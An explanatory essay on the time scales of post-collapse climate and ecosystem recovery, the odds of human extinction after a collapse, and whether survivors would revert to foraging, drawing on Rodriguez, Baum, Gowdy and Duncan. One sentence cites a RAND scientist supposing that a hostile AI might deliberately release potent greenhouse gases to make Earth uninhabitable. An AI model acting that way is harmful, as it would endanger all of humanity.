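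Ice sheets respond slowly because they are kilometres thick, but they are already shrinking. Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025), in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, found that Greenland and Antarctica together are losing ice four times as fast as in the 1990s. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022), in a widely used survey of tipping points, estimated that Greenland would take between 1,000 and 15,000 years to lose its ice after passing its threshold, and West Antarctica between 500 and 13,000. ICCI's *High Emissions May Result in 40m Committed Sea-level Rise from Antarctica* (2024) describes a study with two ice-sheet models in which Antarctica as a whole kept losing ice for thousands of years, raising sea level by up to 6 metres with low emissions and up to 40 metres with high emissions.

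The changes expected by 2300 are smaller, unless emissions are very high. According to *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments*, emissions up to 2050 under current policies will add 0.3 metres to sea level in 2300, on top of the rise that emissions before 2020 have already made unavoidable. A more pessimistic study, summarised in ICCI's *Today’s Emissions Choices Cause Stark Differences in Future Sea-Level Rise from Antarctica* (2025), found that with very high emissions, Antarctica alone could raise sea level by up to 6 metres by 2300. Smith and colleagues' simulations provide little evidence about how much Antarctica will contribute, because their model starts with part of the western ice sheet already in retreat. In their simulations of Greenland, melting continues after emissions stop and slows over centuries.

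Greenland's ice sheet might not grow back even if the planet cooled again. Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet* reports simulations of up to 100,000 years that began with different amounts of ice. In a climate much like the one before industrialisation, the ice sheet could settle in any of four steady states. A smaller ice sheet has a lower surface, where the air is warmer, so less snow survives the summer and the ice can stay small. Survivors' descendants could therefore face permanently higher seas even after the climate had fully recovered.

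The Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, changes much faster. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that a shutdown would take between 15 and 300 years, most likely about 50. Researchers disagree about whether it could restart. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland Ice Sheet melt* describes a simulation with up to 10°C of warming, in which the currents weakened enough to count as collapsed by the usual definitions but recovered promptly when the world cooled. *Timescale competition controls tipping behaviour under climate overshoot* reports a similar recovery as greenhouse gases declined. In other models, a shutdown persists after its cause has gone, and some oceanographers suspect that climate models in general make the circulation too stable.

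In the optimistic simulations, the currents recovered because greenhouse gas levels fell. After a collapse, survivors without industry would have no means of removing carbon dioxide from the air, and its natural decline barely lowers the temperature for centuries. King and colleagues found that the circulation recovered slightly even without such removal, and that the recovery was detectable within two to three centuries in most runs. However, the currents in their model had weakened, not shut down.

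The same problem applies to the sea. Bednar, Baklanov and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing time-lagged climate impacts requires net-negative emissions for centuries* that sea-level rise and the thaw of frozen ground will intensify for centuries even if warming stops at 1.5 to 2°C. To halt them, people would have to spend centuries taking more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in, and a global collapse would end any such programme. Michael Obersteiner, one of the researchers, says the effort would have to last at least 250 years in *Stopping sea level rise and permafrost thaw could take centuries*, a statement from Oxford's Environmental Change Institute.

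### The warming of 56 million years ago

Nobody can observe the carbon cycle for 100,000 years, so estimates of the long timescales come from models. Geologists have one good natural test of these models, the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum. About 56 million years ago, a large amount of carbon entered the air and ocean, and the world warmed by roughly 5°C. The proportions of different carbon and oxygen atoms in the shells of tiny sea creatures, preserved in deep-sea mud, record both the carbon and the warming.

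Archer and colleagues put the recovery at about 150,000 years. This matches the timescale of rock weathering to within an order of magnitude, and it rules out a fast process, missing from the models, that would remove the excess carbon in a few thousand years. It also falls within the range that Baum and colleagues cite for how long emissions could prolong the present warm period.

The match is only approximate. Geologists are unsure where the carbon came from, how much there was and how fast it arrived, though most think the release took thousands of years, much longer than the industrial era. The world was also far warmer to begin with and had no large ice sheets, so the event is a poor guide to sea level. Mammals came through well. Several modern groups, including the first true primates, spread across the northern continents around that time, but they had thousands of years to move and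 no farms or cities in their way.

### Forests, fisheries, soils and species

Ecosystems can recover much faster than the climate, provided that the species are still there and the new climate suits them.

Poorter and colleagues (2021) studied 77 sites where tropical forest was growing back on abandoned land. The soil regained 90% of its old-growth condition in less than ten years. The forest's structure and number of species took between 25 and 60 years, and the total mass of plants and the original mix of species took more than 120. These sites had seen fairly light use, so land farmed hard for generations would take longer. Forest also returned without planning to much of New England after farmers left for better land in the nineteenth century.

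After a collapse caused by warming, a region's climate might no longer suit its original forest. Trees spread slowly, and a region that has become too dry for rainforest may stabilise as savanna rather than recover. Survivors who needed firewood could also hold back the forest's regrowth while their numbers remained high.

Fish stocks can recover in about a decade if fishing falls. Costello and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 4,000 fisheries worldwide and estimated that the median one would reach a healthy size in under ten years with good management. A global collapse would also reduce fishing in the open sea, because trawlers need diesel, though hungry people might fish the coasts harder. Some stocks recover much more slowly. Canada closed its northern cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992 after the stock collapsed, and did not reopen it commercially until 2024, when cod numbers were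 still far below historical levels. Coral reefs, which shelter many coastal fish, would not recover until the water cooled.

How long soil takes to recover depends on whether it is exhausted or gone. Exhausted soil can regain nutrients and organic matter in years to decades under grass or trees. Soil that has washed or blown away has to form again from rock. Soil formation rates vary widely but are mostly below a tenth of a millimetre a year, so replacing ten lost centimetres would take at least 1,000 years and often several thousand. Floods can rebuild the soil of a river valley much faster by depositing silt, but that silt is eroded from the hills upstream. Whether survivors could farm the remaining soil is a separate question, since some land has always been better for farming than other land.

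Species diversity would recover most slowly, because it depends on evolution. New species could restore the number and variety lost, but the extinct species would not return. Davis, Faurby and Svenning (2018) measured mammal diversity in years of separate evolutionary history. They estimated that even if extinctions slowed to their natural rate within about 50 years, mammals would take 3 to 5 million years just to return to today's diversity. Kirchner and Weil (2000) found in the fossil record that the appearance of new species peaks about 10 million years after a burst of extinctions.

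### Does the climate stabilise "within centuries"?

The table gives the approximate time each system would take to settle, counted from the end of emissions for the climate and from the end of the damage for ecosystems.

| System | Time to stabilise | Time to return to its earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic dust | 1 to 3 years | About 3 years |
| Soot from a nuclear war | Several years | A decade or somewhat more |
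| Carbon dioxide in the air | Up to 2,000 years for the fast decline | Hundreds of thousands of years |
| Average surface temperature | About 90 years (64 to 330 in different models), perhaps longer above 2°C | Hundreds of thousands of years |
| Sea level | Thousands of years | At least tens of thousands of years, possibly never |
| Greenland ice, once past its threshold | 1,000 to 15,000 years | Possibly never, even in a pre-industrial climate |
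| Atlantic overturning circulation | 15 to 300 years for a shutdown | Prompt in some models if the world cools, unknown otherwise |
| Tropical forest | 25 to 60 years for structure and number of species | More than 120 years |
| Fish stocks | About 10 years for a typical stock | From 10 years to well over 30 |
| Soil fertility | Years to decades | Years to decades |
| Ten centimetres of lost soil | A few years, once plants cover the ground | 1,000 years to several thousand |
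| Species diversity | Unknown | 3 to 10 million years |

The average surface temperature will stabilise within centuries, or a little sooner if warming stays at or below 2°C. Sea level and the ice sheets will still be changing in the year 3000, and no part of the climate will return to Holocene conditions within centuries.

Archer and colleagues trace part of the confusion to how scientists reported the lifetime of carbon dioxide. In 2009 the air held about 200 billion tonnes of excess carbon, and the ocean and land together were absorbing about 4 billion tonnes a year. Dividing the excess by the yearly uptake gives a lifetime of 50 years, or 100 if only the ocean's uptake is counted. This calculation assumes that the ocean and land will keep absorbing carbon just as readily until no excess is left, but they fill up. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, listed a lifetime of 50 to 200 years in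 its summary for policymakers. Its technical chapter explained that some of the gas would remain after that, but far more people read the summary.

Temperature arguably matters most to the survivors of a collapse, because farmers can adapt to a steady warm climate more easily than to one that keeps changing. A sea that rises by a metre every century or two is a nuisance to people who can move inland. But the old climate is unlikely to return in time to help survivors rebuild. If rebuilding took 1,000 years, nearly all of it would take place at close to the peak temperature.

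## Would people survive a global collapse?

People would probably survive a global collapse unless the catastrophe that caused it had already killed nearly everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that something that wrecked every major institution on Earth would still need another way to kill the survivors.

Rodriguez examines whether hunger, cold, violence or disease could wipe out humanity within about a generation, as a fairly direct result of the collapse. She doesn't estimate how likely the initial catastrophes are, and she excludes any second catastrophe that strikes the survivors later.

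### Three cases, from half of humanity dead to 99.99%

| Case | Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" (under 0.01%) |
| 2 | 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe cooling | "Very unlikely" (1 to 10%) |
| 3 | 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary cooling | "Fairly unlikely" (10 to 30%) |

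The verdicts are Rodriguez's, and the percentages are how she defines their wording. Grilo (2022) quotes her definitions in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*.

Rodriguez doubts that Case 1, which could be a pandemic, would cause a global collapse, and most of the experts she spoke to agreed. If it did, she expects fighting over food to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. A commenter on her essay thought this estimate was far too pessimistic, because half as many people would need only half as much food, and they could keep the better half of the farms and power stations running. Another commenter replied that workers might stay at home for fear of infection.

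Case 2 resembles a large nuclear war. In the models Rodriguez cites, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5 to 10°C in the Southern. She thinks farming could continue in parts of Australia and New Zealand, and possibly in South America and central Africa. Fallout would kill many people but leave most land habitable. A 1983 estimate was that a 10,000-megaton war would make about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere lethal to adults, and today's American and Russian arsenals have about a quarter of that explosive power. Her best guess is that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive.

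In Case 3, a war fought with nuclear and biological weapons leaves 800,000 people alive, possibly in bands too small to last on their own. If bands of ten were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez expects many bands to meet within a generation, especially at rivers, roads and abandoned cities. She worries more that they would avoid each other for fear of disease. Natural disasters and epidemics would probably cut the total to tens of thousands.

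She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people survive, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. To reach that point, the catastrophe itself would have to kill at least 99.999% of people. All these figures are her personal judgements, and she calls the work a first step. She logged no more than about ten hours on any one question, and about one hour on whether natural disasters could kill the remaining survivors in Case 3.

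### What the survivors would eat

Most people in rich countries have never grown their own food. Rodriguez thinks many could learn during the "grace period", a term she takes from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. This is the time after a collapse when shops, warehouses and grain stores still hold food and people can still find fuel, medicines and tools.

Leftover supplies would last longer if fewer people survived. Rodriguez roughly estimates that they would feed billions of people for several months to a year, while hundreds of millions or fewer might have enough for up to a decade or more. In Case 3, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, though much of the food would spoil long before then. The amount left would also depend on the time of year, because stocks just before the northern harvest are only about half as large as at the end of the year, according to a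 commenter. However, Rodriguez left out farm animals, which would add a great deal of food.

Between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers. She assumes that at least 10% of them would keep the land and supplies they need, and concludes that very likely more than 50 million people could feed themselves without global trade or central government. In Case 1 this leaves a large margin for error, since half a million farmers would remain even if her estimate were a hundred times too high.

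It is less clear that city dwellers would survive. Rodriguez discusses several European expeditions whose members were fit and well supplied but died in places where local people lived well. John Franklin's crew starved in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. In Australia, Burke and Wills didn't know how to prepare nardoo, a desert plant that slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless people process it correctly. Rodriguez found nearly all the knowledge these expeditions lacked in a popular survival handbook. Reading about seal hunting is a poor substitute for having done it, but most survivors would have knives, lighters and seeds, and some would have neighbours who already farmed.

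### The chance that every group dies out

Rodriguez also uses a simple calculation to test how pessimistic one would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. On average, eight groups would survive.

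The chance of extinction is much higher with fewer, larger groups. If each group has a 99% risk of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 45% for 80 groups of 100,000 (0.99^80) and 92% for eight groups of a million (0.99^8). But a 99% risk is much less believable for a large group, since it would require that almost none of a million people find a way to live. Rodriguez chose the figure to be extreme. Even in the much harsher Case 3, she would put the risk for a group of 10,000 no higher than 90%. At that risk, the chance that 80 such groups all die out is about 1 in 5,000.

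The calculation depends heavily on treating dangers in different places as independent. A drought in Argentina doesn't kill people in Kenya, but a worldwide change in climate affects both countries. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers would make her results too low, but doesn't work out by how much.

A small extension gives an idea. Let *s* be the chance that one cause, such as heat too severe for farming anywhere, kills every group. If that doesn't happen, each of the *n* groups dies out independently with probability *q*. Then:

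chance of extinction = s + (1 − s) × q^n

To keep each group's overall risk at 99%, *q* has to be (0.99 − s)/(1 − s). When *s* is 10%, for example, *q* is about 98.9%.

| Groups among 8 million survivors | No shared cause | 10% chance of a shared cause | 50% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 10,000 | 0.03% | 10% | 50% |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 45% | 47% | 60% |
| 8 groups of 1 million | 92% | 92% | 93% |

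With 800 groups, the chance of extinction is almost exactly the chance of the shared cause, so splitting the survivors into more groups would barely reduce it.

A shared cause such as heat could also make extinction more likely without killing everyone. If heat raised each of the 800 groups' risk of dying out from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of extinction would rise from 1 in 3,000 to 45%. But if it raised each group's risk from 50% to 90%, extinction would remain practically impossible. Heat would therefore make extinction likely only if it left groups everywhere with almost no chance of surviving.

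### How few people are enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest isolated population with a high chance, generally above 90%, of lasting for many generations. It has to withstand genetic problems and changes in its environment. Baum and colleagues report estimates for humans from 150 to 40,000, and note that some researchers reject any fixed number.

Rodriguez uses 100 to 1,000 people, which is roughly the number needed for genetic diversity alone. Droughts and epidemics can wipe out a small population even if its genes are healthy. She considers those dangers separately, so her turning point is much higher than 1,000.

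Much of the evidence that a small population can recover comes from peoples who descend from a few founders. Baum and colleagues cite genetic studies suggesting that bands of perhaps 70 people first settled the Americas and Polynesia. University of Auckland's *DNA offers clues to ancient Samoan settlement and unique ancestry* (2020) puts Samoa's founding population, about 3,000 years ago, at 800 to 3,300. The population stayed low until about 1,000 years ago, so a few thousand people can evidently persist for about 2,000 years on islands with a mild climate. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly.

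In *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul*, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) instead simulated births and deaths among the first settlers of Sahul, the continent that joined Australia and New Guinea when the sea was lower. Using data from hunter-gatherer societies, they found that between 1,300 and 1,550 people had to arrive to keep the risk of near-extinction at about 10% or less.

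The two kinds of estimate measure different things. Genetic studies infer an effective population size, which is usually smaller than the number of people alive. *Modelling reveals first Australians arrived in large groups using complex technologies* reports that the ratio between the two varies widely and is usually unknown. A genetic estimate of seventy founders could represent several hundred people. Successful founders are also a biased sample, because groups that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study.

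If the true minimum were near 40,000, Cases 1 and 2 would hardly change. Case 3 would look much worse, since it could end with a few tens of thousands of people scattered over several continents.

### What lasting warming would change

Cases 2 and 3 assume that the cold passes within about a decade. Rodriguez says that Case 2 does not cover every kind of climate change and that extreme warming could lead to a different conclusion.

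Stored food could feed some survivors through a nuclear winter, but warming would last longer than any food supply. Even so, farming would be far easier at 3°C of warming than in the first year of a nuclear winter, when little would grow across most of the Northern Hemisphere. Tropical smallholders, who make up a large part of the 1 to 2 billion farmers in her argument, would be in the most danger.

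Heat would also bring more droughts and severe storms. Baum and colleagues add that deserts could spread and some diseases could become more viable. Rodriguez is reassured by the record of natural disasters, which killed just under 0.2% of the world's population in 1931, the worst year of the last century, but that record comes from a cooler world with functioning governments.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks ordinary climate change could not kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he argues that people would find places to live, at the poles if necessary. To leave no refuge, someone would have to release a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. He thinks a hostile AI might do this on purpose, but that it could not happen by accident.

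Survivors who crowd into a few refuges are more likely to be hit by the same storm, epidemic or war, and Rodriguez regards confinement to a small area as one of the more plausible routes to extinction. Canada and Russia have vast areas of cool land, but the Southern Hemisphere has much less, mainly in Patagonia, Tasmania and New Zealand. A nuclear winter followed by strong warming would therefore be especially bad, because most survivors of the cold would be in the south, with little cool land to retreat to as the climate warmed.

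Warming is also slow. In a comment on Rodriguez's essay, Andrew Morton says the path to a hothouse Earth would take from 30 to more than 200 years. By the time of a collapse, food stocks, livestock and fisheries might already be in poor shape, which would shorten the grace period. But people would have decades to move and change their crops. Warming alone seems unlikely to kill 99.99% of them, so a collapse it caused would probably start with many more survivors than Case 3.

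### Newer estimates

Grilo combined Rodriguez's guesses with his own and with forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus. He estimated the chance of extinction from a catastrophe this century at about 0.01% for climate change and geoengineering, and 0.3% for nuclear war. The climate figure is low mainly because the forecasters gave only a 0.016% chance to a climate catastrophe that kills more than 95% of people. Grilo's estimates are not an independent check on Rodriguez's, because they use her numbers. He also points out that the forecasts contradict each other, since they give a loss of that size a lower probability from all causes together than from AI alone.

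80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reports a more optimistic figure from Rodriguez. She estimates a chance of about 90 to 97% that humanity would eventually recover from a nuclear winter that killed 90 to 99.99% of people. Since extinction would rule out recovery, this implies an extinction risk of at most about 10%, whereas her Case 3 puts it at 10 to 30%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives estimates for engineered pandemics from a forecasting tournament. If such a pandemic happened, the chance that it would lead to extinction was 0.2% according to superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and 3.9%, about twenty times as high, according to specialists in the subject. Both groups used the same definition of extinction, which was fewer than 5,000 people left.

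### Disasters that arrive together

Kemp agrees that no single hazard is likely to cause extinction directly, but thinks this is a reason to stop judging hazards one at a time. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* likewise objects that lists of separate hazards do little to show how much each adds to the total risk.

Kemp imagines a sequence of aerosol injection, nuclear war and rebounding heat. The last human dies near Dunedin in New Zealand, one of the places where Rodriguez expects farming to continue. By then, damage to the oceans has depleted the fish that Rodriguez's survivors would need, and a modified smallpox virus has escaped from an evacuated laboratory. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) had already analysed the central link in this sequence, a collapse that interrupts geoengineering. Kemp's scenario is an objection that Rodriguez's conclusions don't answer, because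 she excluded second catastrophes from the start.

Some evidence suggests that humanity could survive a global collapse. Tonn and MacGregor (2009) worked through a chain of successive catastrophes and found it difficult to reach extinction without one decisive event. Baum and colleagues find their reasoning compelling but warn that unprecedented disasters are hard to assess. Kemp also says that a more equal and cooperative society might have survived the same environmental conditions.

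The danger from a second catastrophe depends partly on how long the surviving population stays small. Baum and colleagues think a small population could last for many generations, but probably not for thousands or millions of years. If 80,000 survivors grew by 1% a year, which is fast for people without modern medicine, they would number 8 million after about 460 years. Growth on that scale would be much harder if they could no longer farm.

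## Could survivors be forced back to a stone-age life?

Survivors of a global collapse would probably keep farming somewhere. People lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of human history, and the best argument that survivors would have to do so again is that farming may need a kind of climate that the world is now leaving.

### Why farming began so late

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that nobody farmed in the last ice age because conditions made it impossible. Large areas were very dry. The air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene, and plants grow less with less carbon dioxide. The climate also changed fast. Off California, the water temperature swung by about 8°C over centuries to millennia, compared with about 2°C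 in the Holocene.

Such swings would have hurt farmers more than foragers. Even now, a country loses roughly 10% of its crops to bad weather. In the ice age, floods and droughts that now strike once a century might have struck once a decade, and Richerson and colleagues think farmers would have suffered crippling losses in most years. Stored grain can feed a village through a winter but not through several failed harvests in a row, whereas foragers can switch to whichever plants did well that year. People also need many generations to learn to live mainly on plants, and the climate would have changed again before they had finished.

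The Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean are the best-known example. They settled in villages about 14,500 years ago, during a warm spell, and gathered wild wheat and barley. When a cold and erratic period called the Younger Dryas began about 12,900 years ago, they went back to a mobile life. Their successors began to domesticate the same plants after the cold period ended, about 11,600 years ago. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the Younger Dryas, so a shortage of it can't explain their return to mobile life.

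Even so, Richerson and colleagues leave open whether drought, low carbon dioxide or unstable weather was the main obstacle. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* explains the timing differently, attributing the invention of farming to stronger seasons, which gave people a reason to settle and store food.

### Gowdy's forecast

In *Our hunter-gatherer future*, the economist John Gowdy (2019) draws on this history to predict that people will return to foraging. He expects at least 3°C of further warming by 2100 and eventually 8°C or more, which he thinks would bring back the unstable climate of the ice age. In his view, this instability, combined with water shortages, worn-out soils and the end of cheap fossil fuels, would make large-scale grain farming impossible within 100 to 200 years, and states would then shrink or collapse. Gowdy would somewhat welcome the return to foraging, because he believes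 that most early farmers were sicker and less free than the foragers before them.

He gives three reasons why farming would not come back. Temperatures would be too unstable for grain. Modern wheat, rice and maize would die out without people to sow them. And past foragers never deliberately chose farming, so future ones probably wouldn't either.

The amount of warming is the easiest part of Gowdy's argument to question. His figure for 2100 is well above the 2.7°C that current policies imply. His 8°C comes from models that assume people keep burning fossil fuels until 2300, but a global collapse would stop most of that burning. His scenario is therefore more consistent with a slow decline in which society keeps mining coal than with an early collapse.

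### The Olduvai theory

In *The Olduvai Theory*, the engineer Richard Duncan (1996) predicted a new stone age for a different reason, a permanent decline in the world's energy use per person. He named the theory after a gorge in Tanzania famous for its early stone tools. Energy use per person had peaked in the late 1970s and then slipped, which he took as the start of the decline. He used this measure to date industrial civilisation from 1930, when energy use per person reached 37% of its peak, to about 2025, when he expected it to fall back to that level.

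Duncan (2001), in *World Energy Production, Population Growth, and the Road to the Olduvai Gorge*, lowered the threshold to 30% and moved the end to 2030. He now expected permanent blackouts to cause industry to collapse. In 2004 he moved the start of the blackouts from about 2012 to 2008, according to Resilience's *Olduvai update* (2004). Duncan (2005), in *The Olduvai Theory*, added a population forecast.

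Nearly all of these dates have passed. The outcomes below are based on the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* and, for oil, BOFIT's *Global energy demand continued to rise last year* (2026).

| Duncan's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Energy use per person falls to 37% of its peak by about 2025 | It was about 73 gigajoules in 2025, slightly above the 1970s peak of 65 to 70 |
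| Oil production peaks in 2006 | The world used 103 million barrels a day in 2025, compared with about 85 million in 2006 |
| Energy use per person starts to plunge around 2008 | Total energy supply rose by 15% between 2015 and 2025 |
| Population peaks at 6.9 billion in 2015 and falls to 5.3 billion by 2027 | It was about 7.4 billion in 2015 and is about 8.3 billion now |
| Energy use per person falls to 30% of its peak by 2030 | It would have to drop by about 70% in five years |

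Duncan asked readers to test his theory against the data, and the data contradict it. Energy use per person did stall for two decades after 1979, which he mistook for a turning point, but it then rose again. Much of the later growth came from China, where energy use per person rose from 85 to 115 gigajoules in the last ten years alone.

Even if Duncan's dates had been right, his theory would not have implied a return to the stone age. About 1.5 billion people live in Africa, with farms, cities and mobile phones, on about 14 gigajoules of commercial energy per person, which is already below Duncan's 30% threshold. Duncan described the survivors as living partly in farming villages, so his "stone age" was closer to the world of 1700 than to the ice age.

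### Is the obstacle instability, heat or soil?

Of the three, instability matters most for Gowdy's argument, because it made farming riskier than foraging in the past. His evidence that it will return is weak. He charts the future by copying the temperature swings from the end of the ice age onto the coming centuries, and he calls the result a rough guess. One proposed cause of the old swings is that meltwater from the great northern ice sheets interrupted the Atlantic currents, but most of that ice is now gone.

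Greenland still has enough ice to disrupt the currents, which could severely damage farming. The OECD's *Managing Climate Risks, Facing up to Losses and Damages* (2021) reported modelling in which a shutdown of the currents, on top of 2.5°C of warming, removed about half of the land suitable for wheat and maize. That would be a disaster for a world of eight billion people, but it is different from a climate that swings back and forth for thousands of years. Even without a shutdown, harvests will probably become less reliable. A climate scientist quoted by Gowdy expects the year-to-year variation in grain harvests at middle latitudes to double by 2050. The hypothetical ice-age farmers would have faced extremes about ten times as often as farmers do today.

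At the levels of warming that researchers have studied closely, heat will shift where people farm more than it will end farming. *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes* (Heikonen et al., 2025) maps where the climate would suit 30 food crops. With 3°C of warming, 20 to 48% of current production at low latitudes would fall outside the conditions in which those crops now grow. Farther from the equator, farmers could choose from more crops than today. *Climate change research and action must look beyond 2100* (Lyon et al., 2022) projects that the best land for staple crops would shift towards the poles by 2500 under a fairly high emissions path.

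Gowdy objects that soils in northern Canada and Russia are poor and that temperatures there will fluctuate more. These are good reasons to doubt that the far north could feed billions, but tens of millions of survivors could pick the best valleys. They would also have an advantage over people in the ice age, because the air now holds more than twice as much carbon dioxide as it did then, and levels will stay elevated for a very long time.

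Much less is known about farming at 8°C or more of warming. Large parts of the tropics could become too hot for people to work outdoors for much of the year. Heat that kills farmers would also kill hunters, so these areas would empty rather than go back to foraging.

Soil loss is serious for today's population but much less so for a small one. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland. If nine-tenths of it became useless, 160 million hectares would remain. Even if survivors got only a tonne of grain from each hectare, a typical medieval yield, they might still feed two people per hectare after setting aside seed and leaving some fields to rest, or 320 million people in total.

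Survivors would have to farm without factory-made fertiliser. Baum and colleagues expect the accessible reserves of phosphorus, a mineral that crops need, to be largely depleted. Rodriguez, in a draft essay on recovery, thinks enough will remain for several centuries, and points out that small farms can use crushed bones instead, along with manure for nitrogen and wood ash for potassium. She is probably right about small farms, since farmers fertilised their fields this way long before anyone mined phosphorus on a large scale.

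### What survivors would have that the first farmers lacked

Survivors would start with crops that the first farmers spent many generations developing from wild grasses. Baum and colleagues note that traditional varieties yield far more than anything early farmers had, although some modern ones, bred for use with particular weedkillers, might do badly without them. Many subsistence farmers today work with hand tools, so knowledge of how to farm this way exists in practice as well as in books.

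Gowdy is right that maize would disappear without people to plant it, because the kernels stay attached to the cob, but this would happen only if everyone who grows it stopped for longer than the seed stays alive. Dry grain can last for years in a barn and much longer in a cold seed vault. Many other food species need less help. Goats, pigs, cattle and some fruit trees go wild easily. Gowdy's argument is also mainly about grain, and people can live on potatoes, cassava, yams or herds. Losing grain would be worse for states than for farming, because grain is easy to store, move and tax.

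Gowdy himself describes several thousand years in which small communities without states mixed farming with hunting, fishing and gathering. Survivors in a difficult climate could do the same without returning to a stone-age life.

His claim that foragers would not choose farming conflicts with the second half of the hypothesis he relies on. Richerson and colleagues argue that in a stable climate farming replaces foraging in the long run, whether or not people prefer it. Crops feed more people per square kilometre than forest does, so farmers multiply and need more land. Their neighbours can copy them, sell their land, flee or fight a more numerous enemy. If this is correct, farmers surviving in a single valley could eventually spread farming across a continent.

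Farming arose separately in several regions, including the Near East, China and Mexico, which suggests that it doesn't depend on rare luck. Rodriguez expects it to return within years wherever the climate allows. It could still take a long time, though. People in Australia and most of western North America still lived by foraging when Europeans arrived, more than 10,000 years into the Holocene.

### Farmers who became foragers

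People have given up farming before. The Moriori descended from Polynesian farmers who settled the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, about 500 years ago. Their tropical crops would not grow in the cool climate, so they lived on seals, fish, birds and wild plants. The land could be farmed with the right crop, and Māori who invaded in 1835 grew potatoes there.

The Mlabri of northern Thailand are a more disputed case. *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group* (Oota et al., 2005) reports that the Mlabri have so little genetic variety that they probably descend from a handful of people who lived 500 to 800 years ago, and argues that these founders came from a farming village. Other researchers think the Mlabri could always have been foragers. The Cheyenne of North America gave up their maize fields in the eighteenth century after they acquired horses, partly because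 bison hunting offered a better living and partly because armed neighbours were pushing them west.

The most worrying example comes from Neolithic Britain. Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, found that cereals arrived around 4000 BC, became rare within several centuries and did not become common again until about 1500 BC. People ate a lot of hazelnuts in the meantime. A cooler, wetter climate may have been partly responsible. The case shows that people can neglect grain for well over a thousand years while farmers across the sea continue to grow it. But the British kept cattle throughout, so they were herders who also gathered nuts rather than hunter-gatherers.

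All of these changes were local. The Moriori and the Mlabri were small groups, and the Mlabri traded with nearby farmers. A worldwide reversion would have to include those farmers too.

### When might farming return?

If survivors lost farming everywhere, their chance of regaining it would vary over time. Baum and colleagues sketched this chance by hand to emphasise that their estimate is tentative. They give a substantial probability that a catastrophe would not end farming at all, and a much smaller probability that farming would end and never return.

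They draw a curve between these two outcomes. It starts high because the first generations would remember farming and might still find seeds and livestock. It then drops quickly as memories fade, crops die out and people struggle with a climate altered by high levels of greenhouse gases. The curve rises again after tens of thousands of years or more, when the gases have declined and conditions resemble the early Holocene. After that it goes up and down with the ice ages, with warm periods that have come about every 100,000 years and lasted about 15,000.

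Baum and colleagues suggest, as a rough starting point, that only one warm period in three is stable enough for farming, since humans with similar mental abilities have lived through three and farmed in one. Richerson and colleagues think the people of the previous warm period, about 130,000 years ago, were probably not yet capable of developing agriculture. If so, the absence of farming then is not evidence that the climate was too unstable, and one in three is too pessimistic.

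The depth of the dip depends on how hot the world gets. At 3°C of warming, the evidence on crops gives little reason to expect a long gap. At 8°C the gap could be real, and extreme warming is the main reason Rodriguez gives for becoming more worried that humanity might stagnate for millennia. The greenhouse gases behind this warming would also delay the next ice age, and an ice age could be worse for farmers than the heat. UC Davis' *Cold Planet Stopped Agriculture From Developing* reports that the researchers behind the Holocene hypothesis see cooling as the bigger problem for human survival.

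### What a worldwide reversion would require

Foraging can feed very few people. Gowdy puts the world's population before farming at 4 to 6 million, or roughly one person for every 27 square kilometres of land outside Antarctica. Today's population is more than a thousand times larger. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) estimates that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, or 2.5 kilograms for each living person. Even if the world could feed twice as many foragers as it once did, a population above about 10 million would have to include people who farm, herd or live on stored food.

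A worldwide reversion would therefore require the population to fall by nearly 99.9%. Every farming and herding community, from the Andes to New Zealand, would have to fail, and the seeds and livestock would have to be lost before anyone could start again. The climate would then have to stay too harsh for crops everywhere, yet leave enough wild plants and animals for people to eat. Climate instability like that of an ice age could do this, as it apparently did before, but steady heat probably could not. These conditions are partly linked, because a climate bad enough to ruin every farm would also kill most people. Even so, there is little evidence that warming alone could produce all of them.

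Farming is more likely to lapse because so few people are left. If a war or pandemic left 80,000 people scattered around the world, wild food and stray livestock would be plentiful, and some groups might see no reason to plant anything. Their descendants would need crops again once their numbers grew, and they could start farming sooner if someone had kept seed.

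## What happened after past collapses linked to climate?

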